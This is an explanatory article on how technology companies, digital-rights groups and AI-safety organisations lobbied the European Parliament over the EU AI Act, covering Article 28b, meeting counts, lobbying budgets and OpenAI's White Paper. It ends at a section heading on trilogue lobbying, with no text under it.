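# Lobbying of the European Parliament over the EU AI Act

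## How the Parliament wrote its position on the AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to amend the proposal and agree on one text. The Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023 and approved the final law in March 2024.

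Throughout this period, outside groups lobbied to change the text. Technology companies and trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American Chamber of Commerce, wanted to place most duties on those who put AI to risky uses and fewer on those who develop it. Digital-rights organisations, such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, campaigned on privacy, discrimination and surveillance. AI-safety organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, worked mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. People still disagree about whether this lobbying changed the Parliament's text. Judging that requires knowing the text at each stage and who could change it.

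### The risk tiers and the gap in them

The Commission sorted AI systems by what people use them for. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four tiers. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams or assess creditworthiness, only if they meet strict duties. These include risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the system meets the law's requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and all other systems have no duties.

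Most AI falls in the bottom tier. In his slides *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Kai Zenner put the banned uses at under 1% of AI systems and the high-risk ones at between 5% and 15%. Zenner took part in the work as head of office to Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

General-purpose AI, meaning AI with many uses, does not fit this scheme, because tiers are assigned by intended purpose and a model that can draft a poem or screen job applicants has no single purpose. Zenner compares such models to digital plasticine and counts more than 1,300 documented uses of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, most of them low-risk. Under the Commission's design, a firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3.5 would have been responsible for all the high-risk duties. The model's developer would not have had to share them or tell the firm how the model worked.

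The Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" only once (The Japan Times, 2023). It subjected chatbots only to what it called "minimum transparency obligations", according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). The technology's novelty only partly explains this, because some experts told reporters that they had recommended covering systems with a range of uses when work on the Act began, according to Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*.

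### The co-rapporteurs' draft of April 2022

In the Parliament, a committee does the detailed work on a law, and one member, the rapporteur, leads that work. The AI Act had two lead committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), so it had two co-rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, led the work for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian Liberal, led it for LIBE. Five more committees contributed. Each of the other political groups appointed a shadow rapporteur to follow the legislation and negotiate on the group's behalf. Voss was the shadow rapporteur for the EPP.

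These members' assistants handled much of the technical negotiation. The trade body IAPP describes Laura Caroli as Benifei's lead technical negotiator, and Zenner had a comparable post with Voss. A lobbyist who wants to shape a law early therefore needs to persuade only a few people.

Benifei and Tudorache published their draft report on 20 April 2022, with 309 amendments to the Commission's text. Its explanatory statement contains a rare acknowledgement of outside influence. The co-rapporteurs had softened a demand for "error-free" training data into a goal, and had clarified who is responsible for data held by a system's user. They wrote that most of these clarifications "take into account concerns expressed by industry". Two weeks later the Irish Council for Civil Liberties announced that the draft had also embraced many of its own key amendments (ICCL, 2022). That is a campaigner's claim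 of success, and a match between a request and a text does not show that the request caused the text. The co-rapporteurs' statement is better evidence of influence, though it concerns a modest part of the law.

On general-purpose AI, they insisted that no type of system should be exempt in advance. They also proposed classing any system as high-risk if it was meant to produce, with little human involvement, "complex text content" that readers would mistake for a person's work. Their examples were news articles, novels, scripts and scientific papers. They cited the potential for deception and grouped these "AI authors" with deepfakes of real people.

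This was seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both the idea and its narrowing came earlier than *Byte by byte* suggests. That investigation, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, places the proposal "by March 2023" and presents it as part of the response to ChatGPT.

### Three thousand amendments

Committee members had until 1 June 2022 to propose amendments to the draft report. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) counted more than 3,300 amendments, while Agence Europe reported about 3,000 when the two committees debated them on 30 June. The figures agree if the first includes the 309 amendments that the co-rapporteurs had already written, since members' amendments are numbered from 310 to at least 3312. Voss proposed or co-signed 491 of the members' amendments, according to *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack,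 a database of the Parliament's records.

Amendments give lobbyists a second way to influence the Parliament's position. Lobbyists can offer a member finished wording, which appears under the member's name alone if the member tables it. They can also campaign for amendments that others have written. In a joint statement on the draft, published by AlgorithmWatch, digital-rights groups called on members to support amendments that put affected people first.

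Benifei and Tudorache used this round to cut back their own proposal on AI-written text. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a commentary on the dispute, reproduces two versions of the change. Tudorache and allied members wanted to exempt text that a person reviews and for which someone in the EU holds legal or editorial responsibility. Benifei's group wanted to exempt text in evidently artistic or fictional works. Either exemption would have excluded a large share of ordinary use, and both predate ChatGPT. The later increase in company meetings cannot explain a change made in mid-2022, but lobbying may still have played a part, since general-purpose AI was already heavily debated in the Parliament that summer.

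### From ChatGPT to the committee vote

Months of closed negotiation followed the amendments. The co-rapporteurs and their staff merged competing amendments into compromise texts, then bargained over them with the shadow rapporteurs. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that in one week of February 2023 negotiators held three technical meetings of several hours each, with a five-hour meeting of rapporteurs and shadows to follow. At this stage, a lobbyist who knew the current draft could focus on a single sentence and the few people able to change it. Outsiders can see little of this. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that freedom of information requests do not cover members' dealings with lobbyists, whereas the Commission has to answer such requests.

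ChatGPT entered these talks gradually after OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. A compromise paper of 6 February 2023 restored the high-risk class for AI-written text, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, which summarised reporting by the news site Euractiv. The paper still exempted text that a human had reviewed and for which someone was legally liable. But that same month Tudorache told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth.

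By mid-March the two co-rapporteurs had changed course. They presented colleagues with a plan to impose duties on general-purpose AI regardless of its use, and Tudorache spoke publicly of rules for "foundational models in particular". Voss objected to classifying AI-written text as high-risk, saying that it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Members reported more meetings with lobbyists on AI in March than in any other month.

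The committees had planned to vote on 26 April but postponed the vote because systems such as ChatGPT had prompted members to reconsider, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Some members favoured a separate law for general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. The groups agreed instead to add extra requirements to the AI Act. A member told Euractiv that the deal required the groups to support the compromise and barred them from tabling alternatives, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act*. The deal removed most of the remaining opportunities for lobbyists who had not yet secured a change.

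The compromise replaced the high-risk class for AI-written text with a new article on foundation models, the Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the outcome as a retreat from high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI and attributes it to company lobbying. The dropped wording on AI-written text had never covered all general-purpose AI. But digital-rights campaigners also saw a loss. Sarah Chander of EDRi called the result "much less broad" than the Parliament's previous work on general-purpose systems.

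The two committees adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*). The full Parliament passed it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The EPP used the plenary vote, the last chance to amend the text, to seek an exception for the police in the ban on live biometric surveillance, but failed. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the plenary changed nothing in the committees' version. Any influence lobbyists had on the Parliament's position therefore came before the committee vote.

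### Article 28b

The new article on foundation models was Article 28b, and it is the passage over which companies and campaigners fought hardest in the months that followed. The wording is in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). The article applied before a model reached the market, and it applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. That last point was strict, because the Parliament exempted other open-source AI components from many of the Act's rules. Every provider of a foundation model had to:

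- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and on bias;
- design and test the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity;
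- apply standards for saving energy and resources once such standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write documentation and instructions that let companies building on the model meet their own duties, and keep the technical documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make it clear to people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

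The article mentioned independent experts as one "appropriate" means of finding risks and called for their involvement in evaluating models, but it did not require an outside body to certify a model before release. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

Members added a recital, an explanatory passage at the head of a law, to make clear that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The recitals suggest two reasons. First, one foundation model can serve as the base for countless applications, which differ in risk, so the duties had to be "proportionate and more specific" to the model itself. Second, high-risk status requires a conformity assessment, and members judged that expertise in assessing foundation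 models was lacking and that methods of third-party auditing were still under development.

A product built on a foundation model could still be high-risk. If a company turned one into a tool for screening job applicants, the company had to meet all the obligations for high-risk systems, and the model's provider had to supply the documentation needed to meet them.

### What the final law kept

The June 2023 vote gave the Parliament a mandate for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. The Council had proposed different rules. Its negotiating note sets its Article 4b, on general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, beside the Parliament's Article 28b. In the autumn, several governments, including France, Germany and Italy, opposed the Parliament's approach. Lobbyists accordingly shifted their attention from members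 of the Parliament to the Commission and national governments.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. They replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and split the duties into two levels. Providers of these models must produce technical documentation and share information with the companies that build on them, but the law exempts free and open-source models from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Article 53 of the final Act also keeps the requirement to publish a summary of training data and extends it beyond copyrighted works. The second level of duties applies only to models with systemic risk. That month's *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) tied this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The final law presumes such capabilities when training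 took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

The final Act kept the core of Article 28b, the duty to look for risks and reduce them, only for a small number of powerful models. The Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Gstrein and colleagues, who cite the Parliament. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed reopening the Act to simplify it. In early 2026 members of the Parliament negotiated their own amendments to that proposal, as Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* describes.

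## What records of lobby meetings and budgets show

Members of the European Parliament publish some of their meetings with lobbyists, and many lobbyists declare their spending in the EU Transparency Register, a public database that the EU institutions maintain. These records give an idea of who met members while they worked on the AI Act, and how much money each side had. They are weaker evidence of whether the lobbying changed the text.

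### Two counts of meetings on AI

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, produced the two main counts of lobby meetings on AI from public data. For each count, Parltrack collected the meetings that MEPs had declared. Researchers then selected those whose title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence, in any language, and sorted the lobbyists by type.

The first count, in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023), covers meetings up to 16 January 2023. Of 35,287 declared meetings on all subjects, 1,012 concerned AI, and they involved 551 different lobbyists. Companies had 391 of these meetings and trade associations had 174, so business had 565 in total, or 56%. Civil-society organisations had 130, or 13%. Public bodies had 154, and universities, think tanks and research institutes had 127. The remaining 36 have no category.

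Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC (18), Microsoft (14), Siemens (12), EDRi (11) and Meta (10). AlgorithmWatch, Bosch, Huawei and DOT Europe, a trade association for internet companies, had nine each. The best-known campaigners met members about as often as most large companies did. Business led mainly because more firms and associations were involved. Excluding meetings with Google, Microsoft and Meta, business still accounted for 53% of the rest. This calculation understates the presence of large technology companies because they also lobby through trade associations and have seats on DOT Europe's board.

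The second count found 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, which raised the business share to 67%. Civil society's share fell to about one in ten. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings. OpenAI appeared among the top lobbyists for the first time, with seven. About 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the plenary vote in June.

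Meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Corporate Europe Observatory links the peak to the co-rapporteurs' proposal on high-risk AI that month. The timing fits, but a committee vote was then due in April, so lobbyists would have sought meetings anyway. The monthly total also doesn't show whether companies arranged their meetings before the proposal or in response to it.

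The two totals should not be added together. They overlap in the first half of January 2023, and the first also includes meetings that mentioned AIDA, the Parliament's special committee on AI.

### Political groups and their amendments

The mix of lobbyists that members met varied by political group. In the first count, the EPP and the liberal group Renew accounted for 61% of the meetings with industry but 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of the civil-society meetings and 13% of the industry ones. Schyns describes the Socialists and Democrats as more balanced.

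Group size explains part of this. The EPP and Renew held about two-fifths of the seats but had a larger share of the industry meetings. The Greens and the Left, with roughly 15% of the seats, met industry about as often as their size would predict, but met civil society far more often. Roles also matter, because lobbyists concentrate on the members who lead the work, and Tudorache, a Renew member, was a co-rapporteur.

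The groups had also tabled rival amendments on general-purpose AI in 2022:

| Political group | Amendment | Proposed rule for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Greens and the Left | 1415, with similar wording in 1424 and 1455 | A system is high-risk if its uses are "undetermined or indeterminate" |
| EPP | 1976 | A limited conformity assessment, covering risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
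| Renew | 404 | The original provider has to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 2284 | A general-purpose system does not fall under the Act merely because it is general-purpose |

The political groups that met industry most wanted lighter duties for the original developer, while those that favoured civil society wanted the strictest ones. Renew members said their approach addressed the roles of the various actors who develop and deploy AI. Schyns points out that technology companies were using the same argument.

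This pattern has two possible explanations. Lobbyists may have persuaded the members they met, or they may have met members who already agreed with them, since centre-right parties tend to favour lighter regulation of business even without lobbying. Checking whether members' views changed after the meetings could help distinguish the two, but the published totals do not allow this. They run to January 2023, more than seven months after the deadline for amendments, and do not separate earlier meetings from later ones.

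Research on the previous parliamentary term gives some support to the second account. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues compared lobby groups' position papers with the speeches and amendments of members who served from 2014 to 2019. They used language models to summarise the texts and measured how closely the meanings matched. Technology lobbies were closest to right-leaning political groups, while social and environmental lobbies were closest to left-leaning ones. This alignment existed before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

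The researchers then tested whether the matches predicted which lobbies re-elected members met after 2019. When comparing a member and lobby that had met with a pair that had not, their best method scored the pair that had met higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Members' earlier views therefore helped predict their later meetings, but they added only modestly to a simple measure of how many texts each side had produced, which reached 72%. The study left out individual companies, and Suresh and colleagues caution that a match in views does not show influence.

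OpenAI and Microsoft also tried to win over a likely opponent, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Greens, whose group had proposed the strictest rules on general-purpose AI. She described the meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory but did not report that they changed her mind. By her account, OpenAI gave a presentation on what ChatGPT could do, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". In March 2023, members of Microsoft's ethics team urged her to support voluntary commitments rather than binding ones.

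Lobbyists also have reason to approach members whose votes may decide a law. According to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, Meta met the far-right Patriots for Europe more often than any other group between December 2025 and January 2026. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that Meta was counting on the EPP to pass some deregulation with far-right votes. If so, a company's meetings show where it expects to find a majority as well as who agrees with it.

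### What the meeting records leave out

Until November 2023, only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings, and only for the reports they worked on. They did not always comply. Some members published their AI meetings only after researchers for Schyns contacted them. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, still declared none, and neither did anyone else in their group.

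Assistants had no duty to publish any of their meetings, so some of the conversations most useful to lobbyists were the least likely to enter the records. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants, because assistants and political advisers "do the drafting". The assistant added that a company such as Microsoft, with an office about a hundred metres from the Parliament, holds regular meetings and has its contacts in place long before a new law arrives.

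Another problem is that the keyword search caught meetings on AI in general. The first count goes back to 2019, about two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and AIDA examined AI well beyond this one law. The data therefore do not support the wording of a summary that PYMNTS carried, which refers to at least 565 business meetings "on the AI Act". The search will also have missed meetings about the Act that members filed under a vague title, so the true number could be higher or lower.

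Lists of meetings also don't record what people said in them. Accounts like van Sparrentak's are rare, and hers gives only the lawmaker's side.

These gaps matter less for the count than for Schyns's conclusions. The report, published in February 2023, treats it as already clear that lawmakers would postpone the question of general-purpose AI, and calls this a win for large technology companies. Four months later, the Parliament instead adopted Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models, even though business had most of the meetings.

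### How the disclosure rules have changed

On 13 September 2023, the Parliament tightened its rules in response to allegations of corruption. Members approved the change by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023).

The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) now requires all members to publish their scheduled meetings on parliamentary business with lobbyists and with representatives of non-EU governments. This includes meetings that an assistant attends on a member's behalf. Members may withhold a meeting for compelling reasons of confidentiality, but must then declare it to the Parliament's President. Rapporteurs must also attach a list of everyone who gave them input on a report, which was voluntary under the old rules.

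The rules requiring rapporteurs to list contributors to their reports took effect on 1 November 2023, more than four months after the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. Benifei and Tudorache therefore did not have to publish such a list, which would have been one of the most useful records for tracing influence on the text.

MEPs disclosed far more meetings once the new rules applied. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Porche (2025) counted more than 30,000 meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in June 2024. That was about four times as many as in a similar period of the previous term, and Porche attributes most of the increase to the rules. By April 2026 the total had reached 63,518, almost as many as the 64,151 in the whole previous term, according to Kergueno (2026) in *Who really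 has the EU's ear?*. The old records probably missed a large share of lobbying. They may have missed less of the lobbying on the AI Act, because the members who led the work on it already had to report their meetings.

The fuller records still show members on the left meeting more civil-society groups and members on the right meeting more companies, so voluntary reporting alone probably does not explain the divide in the AI counts. The size of that divide is less certain because some political groups disclose more than others. Porche found that every Green member had published meetings, while nearly 40% of unaffiliated members and members of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group had published none. If the Greens also disclosed their meetings more fully during the AI Act negotiations, the counts overstate civil society's share.

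The records still have gaps. In that first year, 88 members declared no meetings, and "exchange of views" was among the most common descriptions of meetings. Informal encounters do not count as meetings, and members may still meet lobbyists who are not in the register.

### Declared budgets

Technology companies and their associations declared €97 million a year for EU lobbying in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, a rise of 16%. The figure reached €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl.

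Corporate Europe Observatory presents the rise to €113 million alongside the Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI, but the two are only loosely connected. The money covers lobbying of all the EU institutions on every subject, and the comparison starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Companies also report spending from a past financial year, so the 2023 figure cannot include spending in response to a proposal made in March 2023.

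LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint analysis with Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the latest figures for the largest firms. In May 2026 Meta declared at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Google declared €4.5 million in 2025, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Google had nearly three times as many meetings on AI as Meta in the first count, so a larger budget does not necessarily mean more meetings with members. Companies also spend on events, studies and advertising.

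Lobbyists report all these figures themselves, and registration is not legally binding. LobbyControl suspects that many companies declare too little. The register's staff reviewed LobbyControl's complaint about suspicious entries in 2025, which led to corrections worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was unreported spending. The rest was reductions and deleted entries, so over-reporting was by far the larger error in the cases reviewed. LobbyControl removed 16 implausibly high entries from its 2026 analysis.

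Comparing the lobbying spending of companies and campaigners is harder. Since September 2021, organisations that register as non-commercial have declared their whole budget instead of a lobbying budget. For a non-profit such as the Future of Life Institute, that total would include work unrelated to the EU, so it does not measure lobbying costs.

EDRi declared a lobbying budget before the change. LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* lists between €300,000 and €399,999 for 2020, with the equivalent of 5.5 full-time lobbyists, but warns that both figures are unusually high and may be overstated. LobbyControl's figures imply that Microsoft declared about €5 million and Meta about €4.25 million that year, each more than ten times as much as EDRi. Despite its smaller budget, EDRi had 11 meetings with members on AI in the first count, compared with 14 for Microsoft and 10 for Meta. But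 Microsoft and Meta could pay for far more work outside those meetings, including detailed redrafting of the law.

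## What companies asked for in writing, and what the Parliament adopted

Unlike lists of meetings, company papers can be compared with the Parliament's text clause by clause. Companies sent most of the papers now public to the Commission or to national governments, so the papers are better evidence of what companies wanted than of what members of the Parliament read.

### The argument that risk depends on use

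The companies mainly argued that the risk of a general-purpose model depends on how it is used. A firm that turns a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants chooses the tool's purpose, tests it on real applications and decides who checks the results. The model's developer may know none of this. The companies wanted the high-risk duties to fall on that firm, and not to apply to harmless uses of the same model. The US government made the same argument to the Council's Czech presidency in autumn 2022. It warned that suppliers may have "limited visibility" of later uses and so could find continuous risk management impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

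Google first made the argument publicly at a Politico conference in April 2022, where its vice-president Marian Croak opposed applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. Google sponsored the conference, and Benifei and Voss also appeared there. France then proposed in the Council that developers of such models should carry out a lighter conformity assessment themselves. Google responded in July with a paper for the Commission, which Schyns obtained. Google wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

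That autumn, Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer who does not know a tool's purpose has "no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements. In September 2022, the software trade association BSA (2022), which Microsoft founded in 1988, led a joint statement by ten associations. They warned that the proposed duties would cover low-risk AI, apply retroactively and harm open-source development.

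Fourteen industry organisations, including BSA and the carmakers' association ACEA, urged members of the Parliament not to depart "significantly" from the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

The companies' argument is strongest for duties that make sense only once a system has a purpose, such as deciding who should be able to overrule it. It is weaker for training data, which the developer chooses and customers usually cannot inspect.

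### Who spoke for small firms

Both sides claimed to represent small European businesses. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted duties on the developers of large models. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* explains that a small firm that rents access to a model cannot see the training data, write full technical documentation or guarantee the model's accuracy. If the law placed all the duties on that firm, the firm would depend on the developer's good faith to meet them. More than 50 small and medium-sized firms signed an open letter from the alliance.

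Allied for Startups, an international network of start-up associations, signed BSA's statement. The network's own *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups* argues that duties aimed at large developers would also reach start-ups, citing a December 2022 survey in which 45% of start-ups classed their own AI as general-purpose. The network's sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It says that sponsors have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations.

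Sebastiano Toffaletti, the alliance's secretary general, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign BSA's statement. The alliance also accused large technology companies of using "shell organisations" to pose as small firms, citing a complaint by three members of the Parliament about the debate on a different law, the Digital Services Act. Schyns reported no public follow-up to that complaint. The sponsorship is a reason to treat Allied for Startups' claims with caution, but small firms did have conflicting interests. Firms that rent a model benefit from duties on its developer, but those that train their own have to meet those duties themselves.

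### Business opinion in the 2020 consultation

Letters from a few associations do not show how common their views were. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, took a broader measure from 505 organisations' responses to the Commission's public consultation of 2020. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate their concern about six problems, such as discrimination and unsafe AI. They also rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and rules on training data. The researchers estimated these averages:

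| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups but still considered mandatory requirements important. Technology businesses did not differ significantly from other businesses in the strictness they favoured. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

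These results fit the later lobbying, in which companies often accepted that there should be a law and argued over who should bear its duties. But the questions that Tallberg and colleagues analysed did not cover how to divide those duties between a model's developer and the firms that build on it. The consultation closed in June 2020, about two years before general-purpose AI became a major point of dispute.

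### OpenAI's White Paper

The best-documented request came from OpenAI, which sent a seven-page White Paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. TIME obtained the paper from the Commission through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted the paper with the public calls for AI regulation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was then making on a tour of world capitals.

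Three OpenAI employees had first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, but what they said there was less specific than the White Paper. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that general-purpose AI would count as high-risk, and they asked how they could help. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials understood OpenAI to fear "overregulation", but that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

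On general-purpose AI, OpenAI objected to part of the French draft in the Council. The draft exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this exception would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye". Its proposed wording would have exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses if they also periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The proposal included no outside check.

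OpenAI also opposed the co-rapporteurs' plan to classify AI that produced human-seeming text or deepfakes as high-risk. The language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E could in theory produce such content, so OpenAI feared both would become "inherently high-risk". It wanted lawmakers to rely instead on the Act's existing duty to disclose AI-generated content.

OpenAI accepted that AI used to make hiring decisions should be classed as high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses included "advertising vacancies", which could have covered one of its customers' use of GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. OpenAI proposed narrower wording that would cover systems that evaluate people or decide on their access to jobs and education, but not systems that draft job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review.

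The Act required a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. OpenAI's remaining request was to exempt changes made for safety, unless the provider could reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or rights.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default for general-purpose AI | No high-risk status by default, but Article 28b set duties for all foundation models | Partial |
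| No high-risk label for human-seeming content, with disclosure rules instead | No such label, and providers of generative AI had to make clear that people were dealing with AI | Close |
| Exemptions for assistive uses in work and education | A provider in any listed area could notify authorities that its system posed no significant risk | Similar effect, through a general rule |
| No new conformity assessment for safety updates | Perrigo reported no matching change | None reported |

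An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems safely and to comment on the draft. The spokesperson said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

### Whether OpenAI got what it asked for

Perrigo concluded that the lobbying "appears to have been a success". Sarah Chander of EDRi told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now said the exemption for systems without a material effect on decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

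The Parliament's text does match OpenAI's requests, but this is weak evidence that the paper changed it, because OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council. OpenAI may have repeated the requests when it met members in 2023, but the paper is not evidence that it did. TIME called the text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 the "final text" of the law, although the same report noted that negotiations were still to come.

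The timing also does not clearly point to OpenAI's influence. Members had already proposed narrowing the high-risk class for AI-written text by June 2022, before OpenAI wrote its paper. The co-rapporteurs proposed high-risk status again in early 2023, months after the paper. They deleted the entry on general-purpose AI from the high-risk list only in April, according to Table.Media. By then Google, Microsoft, BSA and the US government had all argued against high-risk duties for developers, and Voss had objected from inside the Parliament, so OpenAI's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

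Other companies also wanted the exemption for assistive uses. An industry *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) asked that AI "not used to make final decisions" not be classified as high-risk, and credited the suggestion to the Czech presidency. Council officials had received OpenAI's paper, so any influence it had on this point may have reached the Council's text before the Parliament's.

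Finally, the Parliament adopted duties for foundation models despite the lobbying. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these models a separate category. Yet in May 2023 Altman said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the law and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. The evidence supports a narrower claim than TIME's, that the Parliament dropped a rule OpenAI opposed after a broad campaign in which OpenAI took part.

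### The high-risk filter

Companies gained more clearly from the high-risk filter, which lets a provider judge that its system poses no significant risk even though it is in a listed high-risk area. The Commission's proposal automatically treated any system intended for a listed use as high-risk. Uber told the Commission that this was "problematic" for AI in employment and wanted a "case-by-case assessment". Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to the high-risk status of biometric categorisation, which sorts people by physical features.

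A reasonable argument for some filter is that, without one, software that puts CVs into a standard format could face the same duties as software that rejects applicants. The dispute was over who should decide whether a provider was exempt and who should check that decision. The Parliament's version required providers to notify the authorities if they considered themselves exempt. Microsoft supported the exemption but argued that authorities lacked the resources to handle the notifications. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it wanted companies to keep their assessments and produce them on request.

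During the trilogues, the Commission proposed three conditions under which a system would pose no significant risk. Providers would apply the conditions themselves, with guidelines from the Commission. More than 100 civil-society organisations called this a "dangerous loophole", because a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. The Parliament's own legal service, which had no commercial or campaigning stake, also objected. In an opinion quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it found that the compromise left producers "wide room" to classify their own systems, contrary to the Act's aim of addressing the harm from high-risk AI.

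The negotiators nevertheless agreed on the filter on 24 October 2023, according to the Council of the EU. Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems, such as those that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Microsoft had wanted the decision left entirely to the company, but the law requires providers to document their assessment and register the system.

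### Lobbying during the trilogues

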